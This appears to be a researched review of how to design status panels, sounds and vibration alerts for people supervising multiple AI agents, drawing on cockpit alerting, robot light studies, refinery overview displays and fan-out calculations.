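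*Calm Agent* uses SEEV to consider access to background tasks. In its prototype, the task pills fade to semi-transparent after three seconds in which nothing needs the user's attention. Because the normal state is faint, a fault can produce a more visible change, but the paper offers scenarios rather than measurements of whether people notice.

The model has done well in tests with pilots. Wickens and Sebok report a correlation of 0.85 between its predictions and how pilots divided their gaze in an automated Boeing 747 cockpit. In a harder test, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, 2009) used an extended version to predict how often pilots would miss unexpected events in 25 simulator studies. The correlation was 0.73, so the model accounted for about half of the variation in miss rates. That is accurate enough to choose between two positions for a panel, but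 not to promise that a supervisor will notice 90% of faults.

Pilots missed 48 per cent of the events that were the first surprise in an experiment and 29 per cent of later ones. An earlier surprise helped them notice events outside the window, such as another aircraft on the runway, but not events inside the cockpit, such as a warning light. They missed 41 per cent of cockpit events whether or not they had already been surprised.

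### Autopilot modes and the Nikolic and Sarter experiment

The closest precedent for supervising an AI agent may be supervising an autopilot. A modern autopilot has many modes, such as holding an altitude or descending at a set speed, and can switch between them without a command from the pilot. Mode awareness means knowing which mode is active and what the aircraft will do as a result. Wickens and colleagues mention an airliner that crashed into the Everglades after its autopilot disengaged by accident and the crew missed both the change and the low-altitude alert that followed.

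Cockpits usually show the mode as a short text label near the top of the main flight display. A pilot has to look straight at the label to read it, and has little reason to do so when nobody has asked for a mode change. Nikolic and Sarter (2001), in *Peripheral visual feedback*, tested whether signals designed for peripheral vision would work better.

Instructor pilots flew a desktop simulator of a modern airliner. Their work ranged from almost nothing, with the autopilot flying, to the demanding job of managing the automation. They also had to report mode changes they had not commanded and other events, such as nearby traffic. One group had the standard labels, another had a more conspicuous version of them, and a third had an ambient strip of colour across the bottom of both monitors.

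Pilots detected more mode changes and responded faster with either peripheral display than with the standard labels. Neither display interfered with their other visual tasks any more than the labels did. Sarter reports that the pilots could also tell two kinds of mode change apart by hue, confusing them only once in 576 changes. A colour signal at the edge of vision can therefore convey a little more than that something has happened, if it uses very few colours.

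Pilots with the peripheral displays still missed what Sarter calls a considerable number of changes. Sarter attributes some of these misses to the busy, colourful background of a modern cockpit. In a companion experiment that used vibration on the wrist, detection was nearly perfect even under the heaviest workload.

It is hard to know whether an office supervisor would do better or worse than these pilots. A desk is usually calmer than a cockpit, but the pilots were experts at dividing their attention and knew that detecting mode changes was part of the job, whereas a supervisor in the sixth hour of a shift may have seen nothing go wrong since morning. The experiment supports using large areas of light instead of small labels, but it doesn't support relying on light alone for changes that must not be missed.

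### Moving text and the main task

Motion is easy to notice, but a panel that moves constantly may distract people without telling them more. In *Tradeoffs in Displaying Peripheral Information* (2000), Maglio and Campbell had people edit documents while text moved across another part of the screen. Every version of the moving text distracted them from editing. Text that moved, stopped and moved again distracted them least, and they remembered as much from it as from text that kept scrolling.

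In the games that Heitor and colleagues used, participants rated the permanent display as less disruptive than either the brief displays or those that appeared at fixed intervals, although the study's overall conclusion favoured brief displays. None of the displays measurably changed how well people played. A panel that stays still may therefore disrupt people less than one that keeps appearing, which weakens the case against permanent visibility.

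These findings suggest saving motion for when an agent gets into trouble. If a log scrolls all day, the supervisor learns to ignore movement in that corner of the desk, and movement is a silent display's best way to get their attention.

### How long a fault waits for a glance

Now suppose the panel never attracts attention by itself, so the supervisor learns of a fault only by glancing at the panel. They glance every five minutes, and one fault causes harm unless they see it within three.

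If the glances come at exact five-minute intervals, the fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two of them. The supervisor sees it in time if it begins in the last three minutes before a glance, which gives a probability of 3/5, or 60 per cent. If the glances come at random moments but still average one every five minutes, the probability is

1 − e^(−3/5) ≈ 0.45.

When glances are random instead of evenly spaced, the average wait between the start of a fault and the next glance doubles from two and a half minutes to five, because a fault is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one.

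The table extends the calculation to other deadlines. The last column also assumes, pessimistically, that each glance has a 30 per cent chance of missing the changed tile, a figure taken from the aircraft monitoring that St. John and Smallman describe.

| Time available | Regular glances | Random glances | Random glances, 30% miss the tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| 1 minute | 20% | 18% | 13% |
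| 3 minutes | 60% | 45% | 34% |
| 5 minutes | 100% | 63% | 50% |
| 15 minutes | 100% | 95% | 88% |
| 30 minutes | 100% | 99.8% | 98.5% |

Real supervisors probably check a display at intervals somewhere between regular and random. People watching dials look more often at a pointer that is approaching its limit, which improves their chances of noticing when it crosses. A tile that stays green until an agent crosses a threshold doesn't show them that the agent is getting close.

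A supervisor who glances at a display at random times has at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault in time only if the deadline is at least three times the average gap between glances. To catch a fault with a three-minute deadline that reliably, they would have to look about once a minute. Over an eight-hour shift, they would spend 16 minutes on 480 two-second glances, each of which would interrupt their own work.

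A purely passive display therefore suits faults that can wait at least 15 minutes and that stay visible until the supervisor sees them. An agent that has finished early, stalled on a report due this afternoon, or stopped to ask which of two templates to use can wait for the supervisor's next few glances. An agent that is paying the wrong supplier or deleting customer records needs an immediate alert or an automatic stop.

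Short-lived faults need different treatment. If an agent recovers from a fault within 30 seconds and its tile returns to green, the supervisor has about a one in ten chance of ever knowing about it. A small mark that stays on the tile until the supervisor acknowledges it would record the fault without interrupting anyone. None of this helps while the supervisor is at lunch, when even a persistent fault may go unnoticed for an hour.

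## Showing status by light, motion, text, sound and touch

The designer of a status panel has to decide what it shows when nothing is wrong, and commercial aviation chose darkness. In the *Aircraft Alerting Systems Standardization Study* (1981), Boeing, Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas drew up guidelines for the US Federal Aviation Administration that aim for a quiet, dark flight deck whenever all systems are operating normally. Alerting signals had increased from 188 on the Boeing 707 to 455 on the 747, and from 172 on the Douglas DC-8 to 418 on the DC-10. Manufacturers used them inconsistently, even within their own aircraft, and pilots had begun to see them as a nuisance.

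### Dark panels and positive signs

In *The Signal Rail*, Grella (2026) finds the same rule in Airbus cockpits, where the overhead panel follows a "lights out" philosophy. Its lights stay off when everything is normal, so any light means that something needs attention. Similarly, one amber tile on the supervisor's panel is easier to find among seven dark tiles than among seven green ones, because colours are hard to tell apart at the edge of vision.

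The FAA guidelines give sizes and positions that can also be applied at a desk. They call for two main lights, red for warnings and amber for cautions, within 15 degrees of the pilot's line of sight. Each light should cover at least one square degree of the visual field, with lettering at least 14 minutes of arc high. For someone sitting 60 centimetres from a screen, that means a light about 1 centimetre square, within 16 centimetres of where they are looking, with letters about 2.5 millimetres tall.

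The guidelines also favor a steady light over a flashing one, although flashing gets the highest salience score in Gore and colleagues' attention model. The two positions are compatible because in the cockpit a sound starts with the light and does much to attract attention. A brief flash when a tile first changes is therefore easier to justify on a silent office panel.

A dark tile is an unreliable sign that an agent is fine, because it can also be dark when the lamp has failed or the program that feeds the panel has crashed. Under the guidelines, crews must be able to test the lights, and a signal elsewhere in the pilots' view must show when the main text display has failed. Pilots also have an altimeter, engine gauges and the noise of the engines, so a dark panel is never their only evidence that the aircraft is flying. But a supervisor may have no evidence about an agent other than the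 dark tile without opening the agent's log.

Agents also have several normal states. An agent may not have started, may be halfway through or may have finished twenty minutes ago, all without a fault. A strictly dark panel would look the same in all three cases, but the supervisor needs to tell them apart to decide when to return.

The alternative is a faint, continuous signal that is present only while things are normal. Grella's design uses one even though it borrows the dark-cockpit rule. It draws an unbroken line when the agent is idle and reserves gaps for failures, so a missing line means a fault. But the idle line never moves, so it would look the same if the display program froze. Adding the time of the last update would expose the freeze without making the panel more distracting.

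### The Signal Rail

Grella's Signal Rail is the most completely specified status display for agents so far, with a specification of 45 sections. It occupies one row of a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Grella found that existing terminal programs for agents describe their states in words but animate them all in much the same way. In OpenAI's Codex program, five labels, including "working" and "waiting", share a single spinner, so a user who isn't reading the label can tell only that the program is running.

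The row has a label on the left, then the rail, then an optional value such as elapsed time or an error code. The rail has three zones that follow the order of the agent's work. The left 28 per cent is for input, the middle 44 per cent for processing and the right 28 per cent for output. Movement to the right always means work is progressing. Movement to the left is allowed only when the agent hands control back to the user or withdraws an operation.

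Each of the twelve states has its own rule of movement:

| State | Where | What the viewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Middle | One still mark |
| Listening | Left | A shape that grows with the loudness of the user's voice |
| Captured | Left | The same shape collapsed into a small block |
| Thinking | Middle | A bright cell crossing a sparse pattern from left to right |
| Speaking | Right | Short groups of cells travelling right |
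| Acting | Whole rail | A bar that fills, or a small moving packet if progress is unknown |
| Waiting | Where work stopped | Everything frozen except one pulsing marker |
| Needs input | Left and middle | Two markers alternating, with control passing left |
| Complete | Whole rail | One sweep to the right, then a steady line |
| Warning | Whole rail | A fixed pattern that pulses twice without moving |
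| Error | Whole rail | A flash, a blackout, then a line with gaps |
| Interrupted | From right to left | Movement stops, pulls back and leaves a cut mark |

Four of them look roughly like this in plain text:

```
IDLE     [------------=------------]
ACTING   [############>------------]  052%
WAITING  [############|------------]  HOLD
ERROR    [##### ##  #### ####   ###]  E03
```

Listening, captured and speaking exist because Grella built the rail for a voice assistant. An agent that fills in spreadsheets could do without them.

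The error state suits a supervisor who looks only now and then, because its broken line stays until somebody acknowledges it. Almost nobody glancing at the panel would catch the opening flash and blackout, which take a quarter of a second. The waiting state is harder to recognise because, in plain text, a frozen rail differs from a working one by a single character. A viewer has to look long enough to see that nothing is moving, or else read the label.

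In Grella's voice assistant, the "needs input" state changes to "idle" if the user does not answer within about 15 seconds. That makes sense for a conversation, since a user who has stopped talking has probably left. It would be a bad rule for agents that work in the background, because a supervisor who glances at the panel every five minutes would have a one in twenty chance of seeing the question before the rail went back to idle.

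### Coding without colour

No two states on the rail differ only in colour. A completed task appears as a full line and an error as a broken one, so people who cannot tell green from red can still distinguish them. The rail also has a black-and-white mode, a mode that uses only basic keyboard characters, and modes with reduced motion or none. With motion off, the pattern changes only when the state or the data changes, and the text label is the definitive indication of the state.

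Web accessibility guidelines prohibit using colour as the only way to convey information. Sidekick's scale of green, yellow, orange and red would be hard to read without colour. A supervisor's panel could easily fix this by also changing the tile's shape, for example from an outline to a solid block, or by giving a failed agent's tile a broken border.

These measures help people who see colour or movement differently, but not those who cannot see the display. Grella acknowledges that a screen reader would skip the rail or read out the names of its characters. A blind supervisor needs a separate channel that announces each change of state once, in words, but the specification doesn't yet include one.

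### Honesty rules

The Signal Rail must display only information the system has. If an agent has filled 25 of 48 spreadsheet cells, the rail can show 52 per cent. An agent researching an open question has no such count, so the rail shows a small moving packet instead of a progress bar that gradually fills. The rules also forbid idle animations that suggest work, and figures more precise than the data behind them.

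Grella reasons that an interface that fabricates progress teaches people to distrust its other signals too. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and offers no measurements, but it cites earlier experiments in which a progress bar's animation distorted people's sense of how long they had waited. Those experiments show at least that a designer can mislead users without displaying a false number.

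The rail has two small exceptions to its own rules. If the estimate of progress falls slightly, the bar stays at its highest value to avoid flicker, so it may briefly show more progress than the agent has made. In the waiting state, the frozen pattern is a substitute for the one displayed when work stopped, because the software computes every frame from the current state and a few other inputs and doesn't store the previous frame.

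The thinking state has a larger problem, because its movement isn't tied to evidence of work. The bright cell advances on a timer, one step every sixth of a second, for as long as the software records the agent as thinking. If a request to the model hangs, the cell keeps crossing the pattern until a status rule changes the state, and only the elapsed time beside the rail hints at trouble. The movement matches the recorded state, but the record may be wrong. A stricter design would move the cell only when new output arrived from the model, so a hung request would stop it.

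Grella applied the honesty rule most strictly to the warning state, which the voice assistant omits because it has no genuine source of warnings. The same test would remove states from many agent panel designs. If no procedure can reliably detect that an agent has drifted from its task, the system has no sound basis for marking a tile "on track".

### Priority among states

The rail shows one state at a time, chosen by a fixed order of priority. Errors come first, followed by interruptions, warnings, a need for input, waiting, thinking, speaking, acting, completion and idle. A failure report that arrives late can therefore replace the sweep that marks a task as complete.

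Robot makers also have to decide which status to show when several apply at once. *Mobile Service Robot State Revealing through Expressive Lights* (Baraka and Veloso, 2018) describes CoBot, a robot that escorts visitors through university buildings and carries things between rooms. If its path is blocked during an escort, its lights show the blockage. If it needs someone to press a lift button, that request takes priority over the escort, because the escort can't continue without help. Clearpath Robotics publishes a numbered priority list for the lights on its wheeled robots. A battery fault comes first, and charging ranks above low battery, so a robot that is already charging doesn't show an unnecessary low-battery warning.

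Grella's priority order is more doubtful for a supervisor because it ranks warnings above requests for input. If an agent raises a minor warning and then stops to ask a question, the rail shows the warning until somebody acknowledges it. A supervisor who decides the warning can wait may not discover the question, even though answering it might take ten seconds. CoBot's rule gives priority to whatever is blocking the task, so it would show the question first.

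### How well people read light codes

Grella has not tested the Signal Rail with users. The tests so far show that programs written in three languages draw identical frames in 888 cases, but they do not measure whether people understand those frames. Grella proposes an experiment with twelve combinations, which would compare the rail with a spinner, with and without labels, in full colour, black and white, and plain characters. It would show how much the movement contributes beyond the label.

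Kunchay and Abdullah (2021), in *Assessing Effectiveness and Interpretability of Light Behaviors in Smart Speakers*, surveyed 1,006 smart-speaker users in seven countries. On average, participants correctly identified only 37 per cent of the light behaviours, so everyday use had not taught them the code. Amazon's current guidance lists twelve indicators for the ring on its Echo speakers. An owner sees the one for listening many times a day, but may see others only a few times a year. A supervisor would have the same difficulty with fault signals, because they are the most important but would seldom appear.

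A single small light can convey even less. *Unlocking the Expressivity of Point Lights* (Harrison, Horstman and colleagues, 2012) starts from the observation that most products only turn a light on or off or make it blink. A blinking light on a toaster could mean that the toast is done, still cooking or jammed. The researchers designed 24 ways for one light to vary over time. According to Grella's summary of the results, eleven device states merged into five that people could tell apart.

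If the eleven states were equally common, viewers who always recognised the right one of the five groups but had to guess within it would name the exact state 5/11 of the time, or 45 per cent, whatever the sizes of the groups. None of the 24 behaviours rated highly for states in which the device was unable to do something, which is the kind of state a stuck agent is in.

Baraka and Veloso had better results with lights that had fewer meanings. They grouped CoBot's states into making progress, blocked, and waiting for a person. They then asked 38 people with experience in robotics, design or engineering to choose light patterns and colours for one scenario from each group. Red won 53 per cent of the votes for "blocked", and soft blue won 39 per cent for "waiting". Even experts did not strongly agree on how a robot should show that it needs help.

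In the final design, CoBot's lights pulse red when it is blocked, slowly flash blue when it is waiting, and stay a steady soft blue in its normal state. A green bar rises as it makes progress. Red and green together had been the most popular colours for the progress bar, but Baraka and Veloso replaced the red with dark blue because red-green colour blindness is the most common kind, and because in real use people who had learned that red meant "blocked" were confused to see it on a robot that was moving normally.

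To test the lights, they showed nine videos of the robot to 42 people, half with the lights on and half with them off. The situations were deliberately ambiguous. In one, somebody has taken a coffee from CoBot's basket, and the robot is waiting outside an office for confirmation that the task is over. Participants chose among four explanations and were right 76 per cent of the time with the lights and 56 per cent without.

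Guessing would give 25 per cent, which makes the raw scores look better than they are. If people either knew the answer or picked at random, the share who knew is

(*p* − 0.25) / 0.75,

where *p* is the share of correct answers. That gives 68 per cent with the lights and 41 per cent without. The lights therefore made a large difference, but people still failed to understand about a third of the situations. None of the participants was colour-blind, and all of them could see where the robot was and what was around it. A tile on a panel provides no such context. The lights also did not make participants significantly more confident in their answers.

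Better understanding can also change what people do. Grella reports that, in a field experiment by Baraka and Veloso, the lights more than doubled the help that bystanders gave the robot. Baraka and Veloso describe the experiment as small. The size of the effect may also differ for supervisors, because they are already responsible for helping the agent.

People may notice a movement but not understand what it means. *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025) describes a field study on a university campus in which a robot waved a flagpole when it needed help. Nine passers-by said they had not realised it needed help, and two of them took the waving for a greeting. Once people read the robot's screen, they understood that it was stuck, and some then helped because they felt sorry for it.

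The Signal Rail also depends heavily on the direction of movement, which is easy to misread. Grella cites a survey about Nissan's light strip for self-driving cars in which respondents took the direction to mean the opposite of what the designers intended. In another study of car lights, animated patterns did no better than simpler ones. Grella concludes that viewers have to learn what direction means, so the rail needs permanent labels.

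### Labels and the number of states

These results support using light to distinguish a few states and words for everything else. Light and movement convey exact meanings poorly, and text alone did badly in the Sidekick experiment. The supervisor needs the light as a cue to look and the words to understand what they see.

How few states is a matter of judgement. Three worked fairly well on CoBot, and five appears to be about the limit for a single light. A panel for agents could manage with four: working, finished, needs an answer, and failed. This invented set uses shape and brightness as well as colour:

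| State | Tile | Example of the words |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Dim outline | INVOICES, 25 OF 48 |
| Finished | Dim solid block | INVOICES, DONE 14:10 |
| Needs an answer | Bright amber block with a notch on the left | INVOICES, LOGIN, NO PASSWORD |
| Failed | Bright red block with gaps | INVOICES, EXPORT, FILE LOCKED |

The last two messages follow the pattern that the FAA guidelines recommend for text alerts, with the general heading first, then the part affected, then the nature of the problem. The guidelines' example is "ENGINE NO. 1 FIRE". Anyone writing messages this way also has to be specific, because "something went wrong" doesn't fit the pattern.

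The set combines some states that a supervisor might want to keep apart. An agent waiting for a slow website is shown as "working" although it is making no progress, and a warning that doesn't stop the agent has no light of its own. Adding states for these cases would make the panel more precise but harder to learn. These cases can usually be shown in text instead, since they don't require the supervisor to interrupt other work.

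### Alert sounds

A sound reaches people wherever they are looking, which makes it useful for faults that cannot wait for a glance. It also reaches everybody else in the room. The FAA guidelines limit the cockpit to three alerting sounds, one for each level of urgency, and each has to differ from the others in more than one way, such as pitch and length. They recommend frequencies between 250 and 4,000 hertz, roughly from middle C to the top of a piano, and high-urgency sounds should combine at least two frequencies that are far apart. The sounds behave differently when nobody responds:

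| Urgency | Sound | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 0.6 to 0.8 seconds | It does not repeat |
| Caution | 1.2 to 2 seconds | It repeats after 10 seconds, until somebody acknowledges it |
| Warning | Continuous | It continues until somebody cancels it or the problem ends |
| Time-critical warning | About 0.75 seconds, then a spoken instruction | The speech repeats until somebody cancels it or the problem ends |

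This scheme assumes that somebody is always there. If an agent in an office raised a caution at the start of its supervisor's half-hour lunch, the sound would play more than 150 times before the supervisor returned. An office version would need to limit the number of repeats, after which the panel could pass the alert to a colleague or a phone.

Specialists also disagreed about loudness. The FAA guidelines set alerts at 8 decibels, give or take 3, above the threshold, the quietest level a pilot can hear over the background noise. *Guidelines for auditory warning systems on civil aircraft* (Patterson, 1981), published the same year, recommended 15 to 25 decibels above threshold. If both measured from the same threshold, their ranges do not overlap. Decibels are logarithmic, so the FAA's sounds would have between 3 and 13 times the power of a barely audible one, and Patterson's between about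 30 and 300 times.

Patterson wrote that existing cockpit warnings already alerted pilots "with exceptional reliability", so making a sound noticeable is relatively easy. But noticeable sounds also disturb people, and excessive volume is pilots' most common complaint about audible alerts. An office is far quieter than a cockpit, so a fixed volume chosen to be safe would usually be too loud there. The FAA guidelines call for automatic control that keeps the alert at a constant level above the noise, and any computer with a microphone could do the same.

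Speech can identify a problem without requiring the supervisor to look. The guidelines reserve it for when the crew must act quickly or their eyes are already busy. A time-critical message consists of an action and a direction, as in "PULL UP". The alert sound and the essential words together should take no more than 2.5 seconds. But speech competes with other speech, so a supervisor on a call would either miss the message or lose track of the conversation.

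### Continuous sound

Sonification turns data into sound other than speech. Unlike an alert, which breaks a silence, it can play continuously and let people notice when it changes. The best-known example is the pulse oximeter, a clip on a patient's finger that measures the oxygen in the blood. In an operating theatre it beeps with every heartbeat, and the pitch drops as the oxygen level falls. An anaesthetist can hear both the pulse and the oxygen level while looking at the patient or preparing a drug.

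The oximeter follows the opposite principle to the dark cockpit. Its steady beep shows that the patient's heart is beating and the sensor is working, so silence needs to be investigated. The beep also conveys gradual change, which a tile with three or four fixed states cannot. Listeners can hear the pitch fall well before it reaches any alarm limit, but they may miss a very slow fall, because most people are better at comparing two notes than at judging one by itself.

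Designers have since applied sonification to patients' breathing and to the events on a production line. For AI agents, the simplest version would be a soft click for each completed step. Wei and colleagues measured 6.4 seconds a step for one model. At that rate, eight agents would produce 1.25 clicks a second, or 36,000 in an eight-hour shift. An oximeter beeps about as often for a patient with a pulse of 70. Anaesthetists accept the beeping because everybody in the theatre is looking after the same patient, but in a shared office, most people who heard the clicks would have nothing to do with the agents.

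A merged stream of clicks would also be a poor way to detect problems. If one of the eight agents stopped, the rate would fall from 1.25 to 1.09 clicks a second, which a busy person could easily miss. The clicks would not reveal an agent that kept repeating a useless step either. Giving each agent its own pitch would make a stopped agent easier to detect, but the supervisor would have to learn eight notes and notice when one was missing.

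A more promising design would use pitch, as the oximeter does, but to show the quality of the work. Each click could sound lower as the number of recent errors rose, so that a supervisor could hear an agent getting into trouble before it crossed any threshold. This would work better for one important agent than for eight routine ones, and better over headphones than in an open-plan office. The pitch would also be wrong whenever the software that judges the steps was wrong.

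### Vibration

Touch avoids the main drawback of sound, because only the person wearing the device feels it. It also works when the supervisor is looking elsewhere and, unlike a panel, can still reach them outside the room. In the cockpit experiments that Sarter describes, pilots almost never missed a vibration on the wrist.

The FAA's 1981 guidelines had nevertheless advised against tactile signals because they might be disruptive. They made an exception for signals already in use, such as the stick shaker, which rattles the control column when the aircraft is close to stalling. These positions are closer than they seem, because people can hardly ignore a signal that they detect almost every time. Such a signal is valuable for rare, important changes and tiresome for anything else. It should not be used to report each step of an agent that completes one every six seconds.

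A smartwatch or phone already vibrates for messages, calendar reminders and calls, so another buzz gets attention without identifying its source. A distinctive rhythm might help, but the supervisor would have to learn it, and the results for light codes suggest using very few rhythms. Vibration also ends within a second or two, so if the supervisor is carrying a tray, the panel or the phone has to keep showing what happened until they can look.

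Later guidance from the FAA (2013) treats touch as one of three channels, alongside sight and sound, and asks designers to use a consistent scheme for all of them. The lights on the robot CoBot use red inconsistently. Red means that the robot is blocked on the strip around its body, but Baraka and Veloso used red on a second strip around its base to show that it was moving fast.

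## Overview panels for several agents or a whole operation

A supervisor with eight agents can give each one a tile, but a supervisor with eighty needs a panel that combines their states, and every way of combining them hides something. The panel can show only the worst state, count the agents in each state, rank the agents by how urgently they need attention, or show how far each agent is from where it should be by now.

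To compare these rules, suppose the eight agents are in the following states at 14:20 and each agent's status rule has worked correctly.

| Agent | Task | State | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoices | Working | 25 of 48 done since 13:30, all needed for a payment run at 15:00 |
| 2 | Expense claims | Working | 31 of 60 done, about the usual pace |
| 3 | Address list | Failed | Since 14:18, needed tomorrow |
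| 4 | Meeting notes | Finished | Since 13:40 |
| 5 | Sales report | Needs an answer | Since 14:05, must have a password by 15:00 |
| 6 | Supplier emails | Working | 12 of 20 sent, the usual pace |
| 7 | Market research | Working | Open-ended, with nothing to count |
| 8 | Web archive | Failed | Since 09:10, because the website has closed for good |

The invoices are the most urgent problem. Agent 1 is taking two minutes per invoice, so the remaining 23 will take 46 minutes and finish at 15:06, after the payment run. But because agent 1 is working, its tile looks the same as those of three agents that have no problem.

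### Showing the worst state

The simplest panel is a single light that takes the colour of the agent in the worst state. It needs almost no space, and anyone can read it from across a room. At 14:20 it has been red since 09:10 because of agent 8, so it did not change when agent 3 failed, and it does not show that agent 5 has a question. The supervisor needs a way to take an abandoned agent off the panel, or the light becomes useless for the rest of the day.

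The rule also works less well as the number of agents grows. If each agent is in trouble 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, then at least one of *n* agents is in trouble for this share of the time:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The light would be red 34 per cent of the time with eight agents and 92 per cent of the time with fifty. At 92 per cent, the supervisor learns almost nothing from it. Dividing the fifty agents into five groups of ten, with a light for each group, would reduce the figure to 40 per cent per light, which is still high.

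### Counting agents in each state

A panel of counts would read "4 working, 1 finished, 1 needs an answer, 2 failed". It needs only four numbers, however many agents there are, and shows the scale of a problem. If a shared service goes down and thirty of eighty agents fail, the supervisor can see at once that the cause is probably outside the individual agents.

Counts don't show which agents have problems or for how long. If agent 3 recovered just as agent 6 failed, the panel would still show two failures. People are also slow to notice when a number changes, as Durlach and Chen found with the message counter on their military map. A bar divided into coloured segments would make a large change easier to see in peripheral vision, but a single failure among eighty agents would move the boundary between segments by just over 1 per cent of the bar's length.

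### Ordering agents by need

Choosing which agent to help next takes effort. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich describe three ways an interface can handle this choice when one person controls several robots.

The interface can show each robot in turn, as some security systems do with camera feeds. The person doesn't have to choose which robot to watch, but may miss something brief, as a guard may miss a fast intruder while looking at another camera. The interface can instead show every robot and let the person choose. This usually leads to better choices, but the person has to search through more robots as the group grows. Or software can calculate how much attention each robot needs and direct the person to the one that needs it most.

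A calculated score makes choosing almost effortless, but Olsen and Goodrich warn that a poor score may be worse than taking turns. If the score measures lack of progress, a robot with a broken wheel will stay at the top of the list, even when abandoning it would be best. If it measures movement in front of a camera, a windy day will fill the guard's screen with moving trees. For the supervisor, Agent 8 is like the robot with the broken wheel. At 14:20, a list sorted by severity and then by age would put Agent 8 first, followed by the address list, which nobody needs until tomorrow.

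Sorting by slack works better. Slack is the time left before a deadline minus the time the remaining work will take. The invoices have 40 minutes left and need 46, so their slack is minus 6 minutes. The sales report is due at four and takes an hour once the agent has its password, which gives it 40 minutes of slack. Agent 1 therefore comes first and agent 5 second. Agent 8 can no longer meet any deadline, so it drops to the bottom. However, somebody has to enter the deadlines, and the software has to estimate the remaining work, which it can't do for open-ended market research.

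A sorted list also moves agents around, so the supervisor cannot learn to look for the invoices in the same place each time. Sending people to an agent without telling them why may slow them down too. Olsen and Goodrich suggest that automatically selecting a robot could increase the time a person needs to understand its situation. A panel could avoid both problems by keeping the tiles in place, marking the most urgent one, and stating the reason, such as "INVOICES, 6 MIN LATE".

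### Showing deviation from the expected value

The last rule is to compare each agent with its own normal performance. Suppose earlier batches of 48 invoices took between 50 and 80 minutes. After 50 minutes, a normal run would have finished between 30 and 48 invoices. If the current run had finished only 25, a small gauge could show the normal range as a band and the current count as a pointer just below it. The supervisor would see that the run was slower than usual even if nobody had entered a deadline.

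The gauge depends on the record of earlier runs, so a new task has no band. It also measures pace but not quality. If agent 6 sends the wrong message to each supplier at the usual speed, its pointer stays in the middle of the band. Olsen and Goodrich describe the same problem with robots, which can approach a target rapidly while driving into a dead end. Combining the gauges into one figure for the whole panel would hide still more, because an agent far ahead would cancel out one far behind.

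### Overview displays in process control

Operators of refineries and power stations have long had to watch for deviations in many readings while doing other work. *Functional Versus Schematic Overview Displays* (Tharanathan, Bullemer and colleagues, 2010) describes the overview as the top level of a hierarchy, above displays for an area of the plant, a group of equipment and the finest details. For AI agents, the equivalent levels might be the whole operation, a single project, a single agent and that agent's log.

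Traditional overviews copy the engineers' piping diagram, showing the main equipment, the pipes that connect it, and a number for each reading. Operators have to remember the normal range for every number on the screen. For example, a pressure of 55.05 means little unless they know that it normally stays between 40 and 50.

A plainer style has spread through the industry, and engineers associate it with ISA-101, a standard for operator displays that the International Society of Automation published in 2015. The background is light grey, the equipment is slightly darker grey, and strong colours appear only when something is abnormal, which is the dark cockpit rule applied to a bright room. Many readings appear as small gauges with the normal range marked. The standard itself mostly covers how a company should plan, document and maintain its displays, and largely leaves colours to the company's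 own style guide.

Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, starts from the constraints that a process has to obey. In a water tank, for example, the inflow minus the outflow must equal the change in the level. The designer draws these quantities so that they form a regular shape when the constraint holds and a distorted one when it doesn't. A leak distorts the shape even if nobody anticipated it, whereas an ordinary alarm covers only the faults that somebody anticipated.

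Some agents' work obeys constraints of this kind. Each of the 48 invoices must be entered, rejected or still waiting. At 14:20, agent 1 might have entered 22 and rejected 3, with 23 waiting. A bar of fixed length could show the three groups as segments that fill it exactly. If the agent lost two invoices, a gap would appear. A second bar could compare the total amount entered with the total on the original invoices, which would reveal many wrong amounts, though not errors that cancel out. Designers of a panel for market research would struggle to find such a constraint.

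### The refinery experiment

Tharanathan and colleagues tested whether a better overview helps people who are busy with something else. Eighteen professional operators from two refineries watched recorded faults from a plant simulator while matching patterns of flags on another screen, a task that stood in for their usual work. Each operator used two overviews that showed the same readings. The schematic overview followed the piping diagram and showed the readings as numbers. The functional overview grouped them by their role in the process and showed them as gauges marked with the normal range and alarm limits.

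The operators called out every change they noticed, such as a reading leaving its normal range. The researchers paused the recording at intervals and asked them about the condition of particular readings. These measures correspond to Endsley's first two levels of situation awareness, perceiving and understanding.

| | Schematic | Functional |
|---|---|---|
| Changes noticed | 11.9% | 28.8% |
| Questions answered correctly | 56.4% | 62.8% |

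Operators noticed more than twice as many changes with the functional overview as with the schematic one, and matched about as many flags with either. The result is more impressive because they had used schematic displays for years and had only just learned the new gauges. Their understanding improved less. The one published question had three possible answers. If all the questions did, guessing would score 33 per cent. On that assumption, the correction used earlier for CoBot's lights suggests that operators knew, rather than guessed, 35 per cent of the answers with the schematic overview and 44 per cent with the functional one.

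Even with the better display, experienced operators missed 71 per cent of the changes. They had to report every change, including returns to normal, so they wouldn't necessarily have let the plant fail that often. But a supervisor with a well-designed panel may still miss much of what it shows. The functional display's advantage in noticing changes was also smaller when more things went wrong at once, and Tharanathan and colleagues suspect that a screen full of gauges becomes overwhelming.

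The experiment changed the gauges and the layout together, so it cannot show which helped, though operators' comments favoured the gauges. A research consortium led by Honeywell, which sells control systems to refineries, funded the work. There is little independent evidence, and Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald note in *Measuring nuclear control room operators’ performance in the context of overview displays* that few studies have documented how overview displays affect performance.

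### Fan-out

However good the panel is, the supervisor can give careful attention to only one agent at a time. Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can run effectively. Olsen and Goodrich calculate fan-out from neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). Neglect time is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person needs to understand the robot's situation, decide what to do and give new instructions, though they treat it more broadly as "interaction effort".

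Each robot takes up a share IT / (NT + IT) of the person's time. Fan-out is the inverse of that share:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

If an agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help, the fan-out is 12/3 + 1, or five agents. While one agent works, the supervisor has time to help the other four.

This assumes that the supervisor notices at once when an agent needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a vehicle spends waiting (WT), either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't noticed:

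fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

One minute of unnoticed waiting lowers the estimate to four agents (12/(3 + 1) + 1). In this formula, that minute reduces capacity as much as an extra minute of work would.

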